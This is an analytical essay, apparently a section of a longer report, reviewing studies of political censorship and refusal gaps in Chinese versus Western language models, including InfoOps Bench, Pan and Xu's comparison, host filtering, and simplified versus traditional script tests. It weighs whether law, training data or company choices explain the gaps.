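*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), the widest recent test of refusals, measures whether models will write social media posts that promote claims from state propaganda. A model might refuse because the claim is harmful or because the model avoids politics. To distinguish these reasons, the benchmark also includes 50 harmless political claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed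 the Tiananmen protests. Each claim appears in four differently worded requests, all in English, for a total of 200 prompts per set.

A model complied if its post kept the claim or made it stronger, according to a judge model that agreed with human graders 92% of the time. The drop is compliance on the harmless claims minus compliance on the China-critical ones:

| Model or developer | Harmless claims | China-critical claims | Drop in points |
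|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| Z.ai GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| OpenAI (five models) | 95–97% | 77–85% | 12 to 18 |
| Anthropic (three models) | 70–72% | 55–83% | −14 to 15 |
| Google (three models) | 97–100% | 90–97% | 0 to 8 |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 86% | 6 |
| Mistral (three models) | 95–97% | 94–98% | −3 to 1 |

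The harmless claims work as an imperfect placebo topic. OpenAI's models also dropped by up to 18 points, probably because a post about Taiwan's status is more contentious than one about the Olympics. That still leaves a large unexplained drop for three of the four Chinese models. The fourth, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, behaved much like Google's and Meta's models.

Quelle and colleagues queried every model through OpenRouter, as CEIAS did for its test of slant, and say they can't separate the effects of training from those of filtering. DeepSeek V4's weights are public, so anyone can host the model, and its drops of 55 and 78 points could come from the weights, from DeepSeek's own service or from another host.

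Moonshot's interface for Kimi K3 blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts with a content-filter error. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The list of models in InfoOps Bench dates from 26 July, so Moonshot was probably K3's only host at the time.

### Why blocks need a separate count

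Quelle and colleagues count Moonshot's blocks as refusals, and Liu and colleagues do the same with Alibaba's "data_inspection_failed" errors. This is sensible for describing what users get, but a combined count can't show which refusals the model wrote and which a filter produced.

K3 produced an acceptable post for about 48 of the 200 prompts, a compliance rate of 24%. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 prompts, and for the other 97 or so the model itself declined, weakened the claim or removed it. Nobody knows what K3 would have written for the blocked prompts. If it had complied with all 55, its compliance rate would have been about 52%, which is 36 points lower than for the harmless claims. If it had complied with none, the drop would have been the full 64 points. The model therefore accounts for at least 36 points of the drop, and the filter for at most 28.

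Leaving out the blocked prompts gives 48 out of 145, or 33%, a drop of 55 points. That figure is also unreliable, because the filter probably caught the most sensitive prompts. A tester could resolve this by sending the same 200 prompts to a copy of K3's weights running outside Moonshot's service.

A script that relies on status codes alone to identify the blocks could count a server fault as censorship, or a block as an answer. Moonshot's filter returns code 400, which normally means the user's request was faulty. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that some hosts also return 400 when their own server fails. Others return 200, the code for success, with an empty reply or an error message inside it.

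The wording of the error message is a safer guide. If an error has no explanation, the tester can resend the sensitive prompt several times, alternating it with a harmless prompt of the same length. If the sensitive prompt fails every time and the harmless one never does, the host is probably blocking the sensitive one.

### When one name covers different services

Most researchers can't run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 themselves, so they use commercial hosts. Li and colleagues studied this market in the last quarter of 2025 using data from AI Ping, which routes requests to different hosts. Of the 29 hosts they list, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The hosts differed in speed, accepted request formats, error reporting and how much text the model could take in at once. Prices were mostly close to the developer's own, so testers can't rely on a low price to identify an altered model.

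Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that hosts differ, and they declare this conflict of interest. They didn't measure refusals. They also warn that a host may compress a model, train it further, add safety filters, rewrite prompts or substitute a related version, but they don't estimate how often hosts do so. Any of these changes could look like an effect of law:

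| Difference between hosts | How it could mislead a tester |
|---|---|
| Compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory | Borderline questions may change from an answer to a refusal, or the reverse |
| A shorter context limit | The host cuts off part of a long prompt, and the model replies without the question or its instructions |
| A safety filter | A European host's filter for violent content blocks a question about a massacre, and the tester blames the Chinese developer |
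| Another version | One host runs R1 and another runs a smaller model with a similar name |

The last problem is serious for R1. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output (distillation). All six have "DeepSeek-R1" in their names, but they censored only 0.15 to 0.30% of the prompts that R1 always censored. Someone who chose one of them because it fits on a laptop would conclude that R1 has almost no political restrictions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which a DeepSeek model denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it described the evidence.

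Comparing several hosts within each country shows how much hosts ordinarily differ from one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four European hosts of one model refuse 12%, 15%, 24% and 29% of a set of political prompts, and four Chinese hosts refuse 22%, 31%, 35% and 40%. A tester with one host per country could find the Chinese host 28 points stricter or the European one 7 points stricter. The averages differ by 12 points. There are 70 ways to split the eight hosts into two groups of four, and in four of them the group labelled Chinese would be at least 12 points stricter. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, however many prompts the tester sends.

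#### Checking that the model is the same

The best reference is a copy that the tester controls. CAISI (2026) ran the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, using the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To rule out configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. Its report covers only the model's abilities, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's restrictions are in the weights.

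Benchmark scores can reveal a badly configured model, but a matching score is poor evidence that the model's political behaviour is unchanged. Naseh and colleagues showed this by accident while studying distillation. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored 81.2% on a mathematics test, against 84.6% without the 30 replies, and its GPQA-Diamond score was slightly higher with them. A host could therefore change a model's political answers without changing its benchmark scores much.

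Li and colleagues recommend formal tests of model equality. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the host and to the reference copy, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of answers could come from the same model. The tester should start with harmless prompts. If the host matches the reference copy on those but differs on prompts about Tiananmen, it has probably added a filter, an instruction or extra training on political subjects.

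Testers should also record which host answered each request, the exact version and the date, because a routing service may send Monday's prompts to one host and Tuesday's to another.

### From location to cause

Finding where a restriction is located doesn't show that the law caused it, although writers often make that inference. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the restrictions in Chinese models as required by Chinese law and implemented through both training and filters, and cites Naseh and colleagues on DeepSeek. But Naseh and colleagues' experiments tested only where the restrictions are located. They attribute R1's behaviour to choices during training and don't test why DeepSeek made those choices. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, leaving open whether DeepSeek's constraints come from its training text, fine-tuning or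 filters.

Attributing a difference to regulation is easiest to defend when the difference comes from a filter, because someone at the company must have decided to add the filter, and gaps in the training text can't trigger it. If the official service blocks a question about Xi Jinping, Chinese rules are the most likely reason, though business customers may also have asked for the block.

A restriction in the weights has more possible origins, including the rules, the training text and the human raters. Developers often train models on text from other chatbots, and they could pick up another company's restrictions by accident, since 30 examples were enough to change a small model's answers about Taiwan.

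Looking inside the weights doesn't settle this either. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature associated with Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and uses 30 neutral questions on sensitive subjects to measure the feature's causal effect on the answers. This measurement doesn't show how the feature got into the weights.

The form of a restriction can give some evidence about its cause. Under Chinese standards, developers should limit refusals on questions about China's political system and history, and R1's stock passages would avoid a refusal while staying close to the official position. R1's behavior matches the standards only partly, because a model should also refuse at least 95% of another set of questions, and R1 rarely refused outright. A company that wanted to please officials might also have trained R1 this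 way without any standard.

The differences between Chinese models also limit what can be inferred from location. R1, V3, QwQ and GLM 5.2 all come from companies under the same national rules, yet R1's weights were heavily restricted and QwQ's hardly at all. The Interim Measures regulate services for the public, so a company may be able to comply by filtering its own website and leaving the published weights mostly alone, as Alibaba seems to have done with QwQ. GLM 5.2's drop of only 7 points is therefore weak evidence that Chinese law had no effect on Z.ai, which may filter the same claims in its mainland China service.

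## Models built in different home countries

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all work under the same Chinese rules, so comparing their models can't show how the models would answer without those rules. Researchers have to compare developers from different countries to find the home country's effect, even though those developers also differ in other ways.

### Pan and Xu's nine models

Pan and Xu published the most detailed comparison of this kind in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. In 2023 they tested three Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and an "uncensored" Llama 2 that outside developers had altered to refuse less often. In 2025 they added DeepSeek and GPT-4o.

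Nearly all of the 145 questions have the form "Please tell me about...", followed by a person, event, law or organisation. In Pan and Xu's published list, 74 questions come from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese-language site in 2015. Another 57 come from Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and 14 from events that censors had removed from social media.

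Each model received all 145 questions in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time. This produced 14,500 answers per model for each language and temperature setting, except for Ernie Bot, which had fewer than 100 conversations per setting and answered only in Chinese. Earlier replies stay in the model's context during a conversation, so one refusal may make the next more likely. The random order spreads this effect across the questions, but the refusal rate might still be different for questions asked on their own.

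When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the prompts, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and 2.8% (the uncensored Llama 2). The Llama 2 result is odd because that model was altered to refuse less. Some of its "refusals" may be admissions of ignorance containing phrases that the measure counts as refusals, so a rate of 2 or 3% is probably close to noise.

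BaiChuan refused questions about democracy movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders, policies or historical events. The other Chinese models refused topics in a similar order. This pattern is consistent with companies following the censors' priorities, but censors have also removed the most text on those subjects, so a lack of training text could also explain it.

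#### Length and accuracy

The evidence on length is weaker than the published summary suggests. With refusals removed, the Chinese models' answers average about 360 characters and the American models' about 505. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o, whose answers are nearly 1,000 characters long. Without GPT-4o, the American average is about 390. ChatGLM's and DeepSeek's answers are about as long as GPT-4's or longer.

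It is more informative to compare each model with itself. Pan and Xu also report answer lengths for 30 questions that they consider less sensitive, such as those about Mao Zedong and China's charity law. The table gives average lengths in characters, without refusals:

| Model | Less-sensitive questions | All 145 questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 591 | 406 | −31% |
| Ernie Bot | 322 | 247 | −23% |
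| BaiChuan | 422 | 337 | −20% |
| GPT-4o | 1,114 | 982 | −12% |
| GPT-4 | 415 | 386 | −7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 546 | 516 | −5% |
| ChatGLM | 457 | 447 | −2% |
| Llama 2 (both versions) | 327 | 323 | −1% |

Three of the four Chinese models wrote noticeably less when the sensitive questions were included, and a generally terse style can't explain that. Part of the drop occurs because there is less to say about a protest in one village than about Mao. This is presumably why GPT-4o's answers also got shorter. Missing training text could make the drop larger for Chinese models.

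DeepSeek was the least accurate, with about 22% of its responses completely inaccurate. Ernie Bot's rate was 11.6 percentage points above GPT-3.5's. According to the supplement, the Chinese models were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, but its regression table doesn't support this for BaiChuan or ChatGLM, which were only 2.2 and 2.5 points worse, with standard errors of 3.4 points.

BaiChuan's low rate, 8.32%, is also partly a result of its refusals. It refuses 60% of the time, so it has fewer chances to be wrong, and Pan and Xu evidently don't count a refusal as an inaccurate answer. If the 8.32% is a share of all responses, as their wording suggests, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate. The same adjustment raises DeepSeek's figure to about 34%.

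### Rival explanations for the gap

To test whether censored Chinese training text could explain the refusals, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. Refusals were more common in Chinese, as that explanation predicts, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This only partly answers the question, because a model trained mostly on Chinese text may lack the same facts in every language. The questions also aren't exact translations. The Chinese version asks about the "three years of difficulty" and the "June Fourth incident", while the English one asks about the "Great Chinese Famine" and the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre".

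#### The less-sensitive questions

The 30 less-sensitive questions serve as placebo topics, which include Xi Jinping, George Orwell's *1984*, the famine and the social credit system. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, and the gap with the American models shrank. If the Chinese models refused more because their developers had less money or expertise, or were more cautious in general, they should have refused questions about Mao roughly as often as questions about Tiananmen. The smaller gap is good evidence that such differences between developers don't fully explain the refusals.

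The placebo comparison is much weaker evidence against the training-text explanation because of how Pan and Xu chose the 30 placebo questions. They selected topics using their own judgement, then searched Baidu to confirm that information on each was available. The placebo topics are therefore topics on which the censored Chinese web has plenty of text. If missing text causes refusals, it does so mainly on the other 115 questions, and subtracting the placebo gap leaves most of that effect in the estimate.

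Other features of the test make the contrast too small. Pan and Xu say that China censors particular viewpoints on some of the 30 topics, so the rules may raise refusals there too. They also compare the 30 questions with the full set of 145, which includes those 30. DeepSeek refused 36% of the full set, so if it had refused none of the 30, it would have refused 45% of the other 115. Some of the test's errors make the contrast too large and others make it too small, and nobody knows their sizes, so the difference between the two gaps is a poor estimate of how many points the law adds.

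#### ChatGLM and the date of the Measures

The study's version of ChatGLM predates the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Its 10% refusal rate is much lower than those of the later Chinese models, while the American models' rates barely differ between the two periods. This resembles a comparison before and after the law, but only one of the Chinese models predates it.

Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate, and later evidence makes this more plausible. ChatGLM came from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), a company with roots at Tsinghua University. When Quelle and colleagues tested Z.ai's GLM 5.2, nearly three years after the Measures took effect, it was again the least restricted of the Chinese models. Low refusal may therefore be a lasting trait of this company's models and have little to do with the date.

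ChatGLM was also subject to regulation. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) lists older Chinese laws on online content, which had banned incitement to overthrow the government since 1997 and defamation of "heroes and martyrs" since at least 2020. At most, comparing ChatGLM with later models could show what the AI rules added to those laws.

Pan and Xu write that the ChatGLM pattern is "suggestive of regulatory influence" but doesn't identify an effect, and that their study as a whole doesn't establish a causal link. They also can't rule out that training text, engineering choices and general model tendencies contribute.

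They do cite some direct evidence that officials make companies change their systems. The Cyberspace Administration of China ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. It reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The regulator has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success. The changes also happened about two years after Pan and Xu tested BaiChuan, so they can't explain its 60%. But they show that regulatory pressure can affect both the training data and the filters.

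### How little nine models can show

All four Chinese models refused more than all five American ones. To see how surprising that is, imagine that someone had assigned the label "Chinese" to four of the nine models at random. The number of ways to do this is

$$\binom{9}{4}=126$$

and only one of them puts the label on the four models that refuse most. If the labels were exchangeable, meaning that country had no connection with refusal, this ordering would have a probability of 1 in 126, or 0.8%.

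However, the nine models come from only six developers, if the uncensored Llama 2 counts as Meta's. OpenAI made three of the models, and GPT-4's low refusal rate is hardly independent of GPT-3.5's, because the two models share staff, data and policies. With four Chinese developers and two American ones, there are 15 ways to assign the country labels, so the probability rises to 1 in 15, or 6.7%. If the people who altered Llama 2 count as a separate American developer, it is 1 in 35.

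More conversations wouldn't change these odds, but one more American developer with a low refusal rate would lower them from 1 in 15 to 1 in 35. The small standard errors in Pan and Xu's regressions don't affect them either, because they are calculated with the 145 questions as the sample. They indicate only whether BaiChuan would refuse more than GPT-3.5 on other questions of this kind.

The calculation also doesn't account for confounding. If every Chinese developer's model refused more because the Chinese web lacks text about protests, the ordering would be the same and its probability would still be 1 in 126.

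### Tests of newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long out of date, and newer tests show a less uniform pattern. A July 2026 test by Quelle and colleagues covered models from three Chinese developers and five others. Compliance dropped sharply on claims critical of China for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, but not for Z.ai's.

The same kind of calculation works here, using each developer's average drop. There are 56 ways to pick three developers out of eight. Only two of them, the true grouping and the one that replaces Z.ai with OpenAI, produce a gap at least as large as the real one, so the probability of a random grouping doing so is 1 in 28. This is stronger evidence than the 1 in 15 from Pan and Xu's data, even though one Chinese company breaks the pattern, because the test includes more developers from outside China. Liu and colleagues found weaker evidence with eight models, where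 24% of the possible labelings matched or exceeded their gap. The gap also depended on which models they included.

Chinese and American models can refuse at similar rates when the questions aren't chosen for their sensitivity in China. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on a broad range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%).

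DeepSeek refused most often on topics that are sensitive in China. But OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, also flagged those topics more than any others, most often for violence. Some of the refusals that researchers attribute to Chinese censorship could therefore come from ordinary safety filters, and asking equally violent questions about other countries would help show how many.

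### Political figures in six languages

Most of this evidence comes from Chinese and American models, so it is hard to separate what is particular to China from what happens in any country. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) also included models from Russia, France and Israel. They asked 14 models "Tell me about [name]" for 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals.

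The refusals were error messages, stock texts that a service repeats when asked about many different people, or refusals that the model wrote itself. Error messages and stock texts suggest a filter outside the model. The two Russian models, YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat, often gave stock texts. They had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that there was plenty of information online and linked to Yandex's own search engine.

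DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen likewise refused more often when asked about Chinese-born figures than about others. This domestic pattern isn't enough to show the effect of a national law. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. American law doesn't forbid a chatbot to describe American politicians, so this is almost certainly Google's own policy. A company can be most cautious about politics at home because most of its customers, potential lawsuits and the journalists who cover it are there.

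The Russian results are also hard to link to AI rules. Noels and colleagues discuss China's Interim Measures and the European AI Act but name no Russian equivalent. General speech laws, such as the 2022 ban on "false information" about the armed forces, may have influenced both companies, and the Russian state owns most of Sberbank. The Russian figures are therefore, at best, evidence of a regime effect.

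Some refusals probably have nothing to do with politics. DeepSeek, Qwen and the models from France's Mistral all refused most often in Arabic, which suggests weaker knowledge in that language. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that a model may decline because it doesn't know the person.

#### Omissions that the method cannot detect

Baidu's model, which the study calls Wenxiaoyan after its app, had a low refusal rate for Chinese-born figures but often left out facts that other models mentioned. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out something, such as an accusation of war crimes, that at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned.

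This rule can miss a fact that every Chinese company suppresses, which is exactly the kind of omission a study of regulation should find. Three of the 14 models are Chinese. If all 14 describe a person and the three Chinese models leave out the same accusation, at most 11 of the 14 (78.6%) can mention it. That is just below the threshold, so the method records no omission.

The sample is small too, because only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had a criminal accusation that enough models agreed on. One person therefore changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also shorter than average, which leaves less room for any given fact.

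### Ideology by country of origin

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) studied how favourably models describe people. Noels and colleagues reused most of the models' replies, and the two research groups overlap, so the studies aren't independent evidence.

In late 2024, researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how positively the description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. They labeled the people using a set of 61 tags for political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged each model's scores by tag.

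The results are harder to interpret when each model rates its own descriptions. Two models could write nearly identical paragraphs about a dissident and still get different scores because one treats the word "activist" as praise. Having a single outside model rate all the descriptions would separate differences in writing from differences in rating.

The scores differed by region, mostly as expected. Western models were more favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. A 2024 preprint of the study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, also compares Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese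 leaders. Because the two groups differed in both country and language, this comparison can't show how much either contributes.

The models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, but the study included only two, Jais (30 billion parameters) and Silma (9 billion). Both are much smaller than most of the Western models, so their size could account for some of the difference. A model's origin can also be unclear. Vikhr Nemo, one of three Russian models in the study, is a further-trained version of Mistral Nemo, which is mainly French.

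Differences between models from the same country matter just as much when looking for an effect of law. In the preprint, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the American range. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was more favourable to people who support China and Russia, and Alibaba's to people who support the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu develops its model for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, two companies under the same rules built models with different slants because they have different customers.

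The published version says that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and that these influences are hard for outsiders to separate. The preprint states that the study didn't aim to identify causes.

### Matching the models

Researchers can remove some of these differences by comparing models that are alike in other respects. Each kind of matching has its own drawback:

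| Match on | Why it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small models know less and invent more | Developers rarely disclose the size of closed models |
| Release date | Training methods and typical refusal rates change quickly | Companies may release few comparable models in the same months |
| Openness | Compares published weights with published weights | A company may leave its weights nearly unrestricted and filter its own service, so open models can understate the law's effect |
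| Access route | Keeps one service's filters from being compared with another's bare model | Testing every model without filters excludes the hard blocks, which are the clearest signs of regulation |

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.2 (90 billion) are the one good match in Noels and colleagues' list. Both companies published the weights in September 2024, and the version names suggest that the same commercial host ran both models. Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese-born figures than about others, while the study reports no comparable pattern for Llama with US-born figures. Size, release date, host and the filters on Alibaba's own service are unlikely to explain that contrast. Chinese law could explain it, but so could differences in training text, post-training or the companies' markets.

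Differences in model size can affect the comparison, so Noels and colleagues excluded the smallest models, which often failed to recognise the people in the questions. Pan and Xu's study has a similar problem with dates. DeepSeek and GPT-4o are its only models from 2025, so a comparison limited to that year would have one model per country.

Matching also makes it harder to rule out chance. With four Chinese and four American developers, there are 70 ways to assign the country labels. If the developers are in four matched pairs, the labels can only be swapped within each pair, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 ways. Even if the Chinese model refuses more in every pair, chance alone would produce that result one time in 16, or one time in 32 with five pairs. A study should therefore match closely on a few important features and include as many developers as it can, including some from countries other than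 China and the United States.

### A foreign developer under Chinese law

Chinese companies share a language, a censored web and a home market as well as a government, and matching can't remove those shared influences. The most useful additional case would be a foreign developer that offers its own model in mainland China and follows Chinese rules there. Here are invented refusal rates on political questions for such a company and for a Chinese competitor:

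| | Service abroad | Service in mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreign developer** | 2% | 45% |
| **Chinese developer** | 30% | 50% |

If the foreign company uses the same base model for both services, neither gaps in the training text nor a Chinese company culture can explain its 43-point increase. Most of the increase would have to come from operating in China, including the effects of the law, official pressure and local customers' wishes. The Chinese developer's increase is only 20 points, perhaps because its service abroad already includes many of the measures it uses to comply at home.

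If the foreign developer instead refused only 10% of the questions on the mainland and the authorities accepted this, the rules would require far fewer refusals than the Chinese developer's 50%.

#### Bing and Baidu

Search engines provide a precedent, because Microsoft's Bing competes with Baidu in mainland China. In 2014, GreatFire, a site that monitors Chinese censorship, published an early comparison by a researcher using the pseudonym Xia Chu. According to Quartz's *Here’s why Bing China censors this cute tank-dog*, Xia compared Bing's results inside and outside China for more than 30,000 terms and found that Bing blocked results more aggressively than Baidu.

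Citizen Lab's 2023 study examined eight search platforms available in China and found more than 60,000 censorship rules. Some rules removed every result for a search, while others allowed results only from certain sources. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more search results. Bing also restricted results from more websites on average. Microsoft told Fox News that it was looking into the findings but hadn't yet been able to analyse them fully.

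Counting rules would have given the wrong ranking here, because one rule that applies to every search containing a leader's name affects more people than a hundred rules that each target a long, specific phrase. Chatbot studies have the same problem when they count blocked questions without considering how often people ask them.

The comparison shows that a non-Chinese company can restrict political content as heavily as a Chinese one. Microsoft, which is American-run and built its search engine for the rest of the world, did so when it served users in mainland China. This is better evidence for a serving effect than any comparison between Chinese and American chatbots, because nothing about Microsoft's home country would lead it to hide Chinese political content.

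The law may not have required everything Bing removed. GreatFire's *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship* reports that Microsoft dropped some of its censorship rules after hearing about the findings, so it evidently believed it could operate without them. A foreign company may find it harder than Baidu does to judge what officials will tolerate, and may choose broad rules to be safe. Bing may also have had more pages to censor, if its index included foreign pages that Baidu had never collected.

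A chatbot version of this comparison would need a foreign company that uses its own model in mainland China. If the company put its brand on a Chinese developer's model, the training text and post-training would still be Chinese. Researchers would also want to test the company's private weights with the filters off, which would require its help. The Bing studies could observe only search results, so they show what a foreign company blocks under Chinese law but not whether it would train a model differently.

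## Experiments that separate language, training data and subject from law

Comparisons of models from different countries often vary the language of the prompt as well. Buyl and colleagues, for example, compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. Researchers can remove that difference by translating the prompt, and they can also change the country that a question asks about. Neither change affects the law that binds the developer, so these experiments show what besides law may contribute to differences between models from different countries.

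### Why language is a poor stand-in for law

People write Chinese under very different laws in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and emigrant communities elsewhere. The Interim Measures cover a service's answer to a question asked in English in Shanghai, but not to one asked in Chinese in Taipei.

The language of a prompt also changes which training text matters most for the answer. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Chinese and English share few of them. Chinese training documents therefore influence a model's Chinese answers more than its English ones. Companies may also write their keyword lists and post-training examples mainly in one language. A gap between a model's Chinese and English answers can come from the training documents, the keyword lists or the post-training examples.

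Language is also related to where a model was built. Buyl and colleagues note that YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may make up more of its training data than it does for Claude, which supports all six official United Nations languages.

Suppose, with invented refusal rates, that a researcher tests two models in both languages:

| | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
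|---|---|---|
| **Chinese model** | 40% | 25% |
| **American model** | 5% | 3% |

A study that asked each model questions only in its home language would find a 37-point gap in refusal rates. Switching the Chinese model to English lowers its refusal rate by 15 points and narrows the gap to 22. Switching the American model to Chinese instead narrows the gap by only 2 points, to 35. Both results are valid, and they differ because language has a larger effect on the Chinese model. A study should therefore test both models in both languages, as Pan and Xu did, and report all four refusal rates.

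### One language in two scripts

A researcher can put the same question to the same model in simplified and traditional Chinese characters and compare the answers. This changes the training text that the model draws on without translating the question, because writers in mainland China and Singapore use simplified characters, while most writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. Characters that differ between the scripts have different computer codes, so a model can distinguish the two versions even when the wording is identical.

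| The comparison holds fixed | The comparison does not hold fixed |
|---|---|
| The model, its developer and the law that applies | How much training text exists in each script |
| Grammar and nearly all of the wording | Who wrote that text, and under what censorship |
| The subject of the question | The culture and interests of each script's writers |
| Search tools and other settings | Any post-training or filter that treats the scripts differently |

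Vocabulary also differs by region. Software is *ruanjian* on the mainland and *ruanti* in Taiwan, so a careful tester would write each question four ways, using each region's words in both simplified and traditional characters. If the answers change with the words but not with the characters, the script alone doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison could also help show where a Chinese service applies a restriction. The filters that Ablove and colleagues found on incoming questions at DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao treat the two scripts alike. If one of these services answers differently in the two scripts, the model is a more likely source of the difference than its filter on incoming questions.

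#### Seven Western models

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, used this design on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, none of which needs Chinese approval. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked seven models to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including 582 terms from Chinese censors' blocklists and 500 political prisoners. As a control, they also asked about 491 random nouns with no political meaning. They repeated each question ten times in each script.

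In one example, when asked about the Uyghurs in simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described their language, farming and festivals, then mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

Across all the subjects, the results are less clear. The researchers counted refusals, scored how opinionated each answer was, and trained a classifier to recognise text that resembles censored writing. They also measured how closely the answers associated each subject with positive or negative adjectives. The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant difference between scripts when prompted in Chinese:

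| Measure | Models that differed on sensitive subjects | Of those, models that also differed on random nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, in either direction | 6 | 1 |
| Opinionated language | 4 | 2 |
| Resemblance to censored text | 4 | 1 |
| Association with opinionated adjectives | 3 | 2 |

The models differed more often on sensitive subjects than on nouns, as they would if their training text were censored. But a significant gap on sensitive subjects and none on nouns doesn't establish that the two gaps differ, especially when there are fewer than half as many nouns. A stronger test would subtract the gap on nouns from the gap on sensitive subjects.

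Unexpectedly, the seven models together refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times) than in simplified ones (7,850 times). Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 87% of that difference, and sexual terms drew the most refusals. These refusals look more like a result of uneven safety training than of censorship bias, although Ahmed and colleagues count a difference in either direction as possible evidence of such bias.

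The classifier may respond to style as well as censorship. It learned to separate articles in Baidu's online encyclopedia from articles in Chinese Wikipedia, and it then correctly sorted 91% of a set of news stories from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*, but these sources differ in both respects. The researchers converted every answer to simplified characters before scoring it, but this may leave Taiwanese vocabulary in place, and the classifier may react to it. Its results for the two Claude models also contradict the theory, since it flagged almost none of their simplified Chinese answers and many of their traditional Chinese ones.

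The clearest pattern is in tone. With Chinese prompts, six of the seven models gave more opinionated answers in traditional characters than in simplified ones. The same six were more positive about the Chinese government and other officially favoured subjects when answering in simplified characters. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences between people who write in the two scripts, or different amounts of text in each, could contribute to these results.

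### State-written text in models from any country

Ahmed and colleagues inferred the influence of censored text from what the models wrote. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for the text itself and then tested its effect on a model. They started from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to scripts from the Chinese government, and the other 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

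#### From the training data to the answers

The researchers compared these articles with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training collection built from web crawls. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that copying was likely. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

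The share of matching documents was much higher on the subjects that censorship studies cover. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

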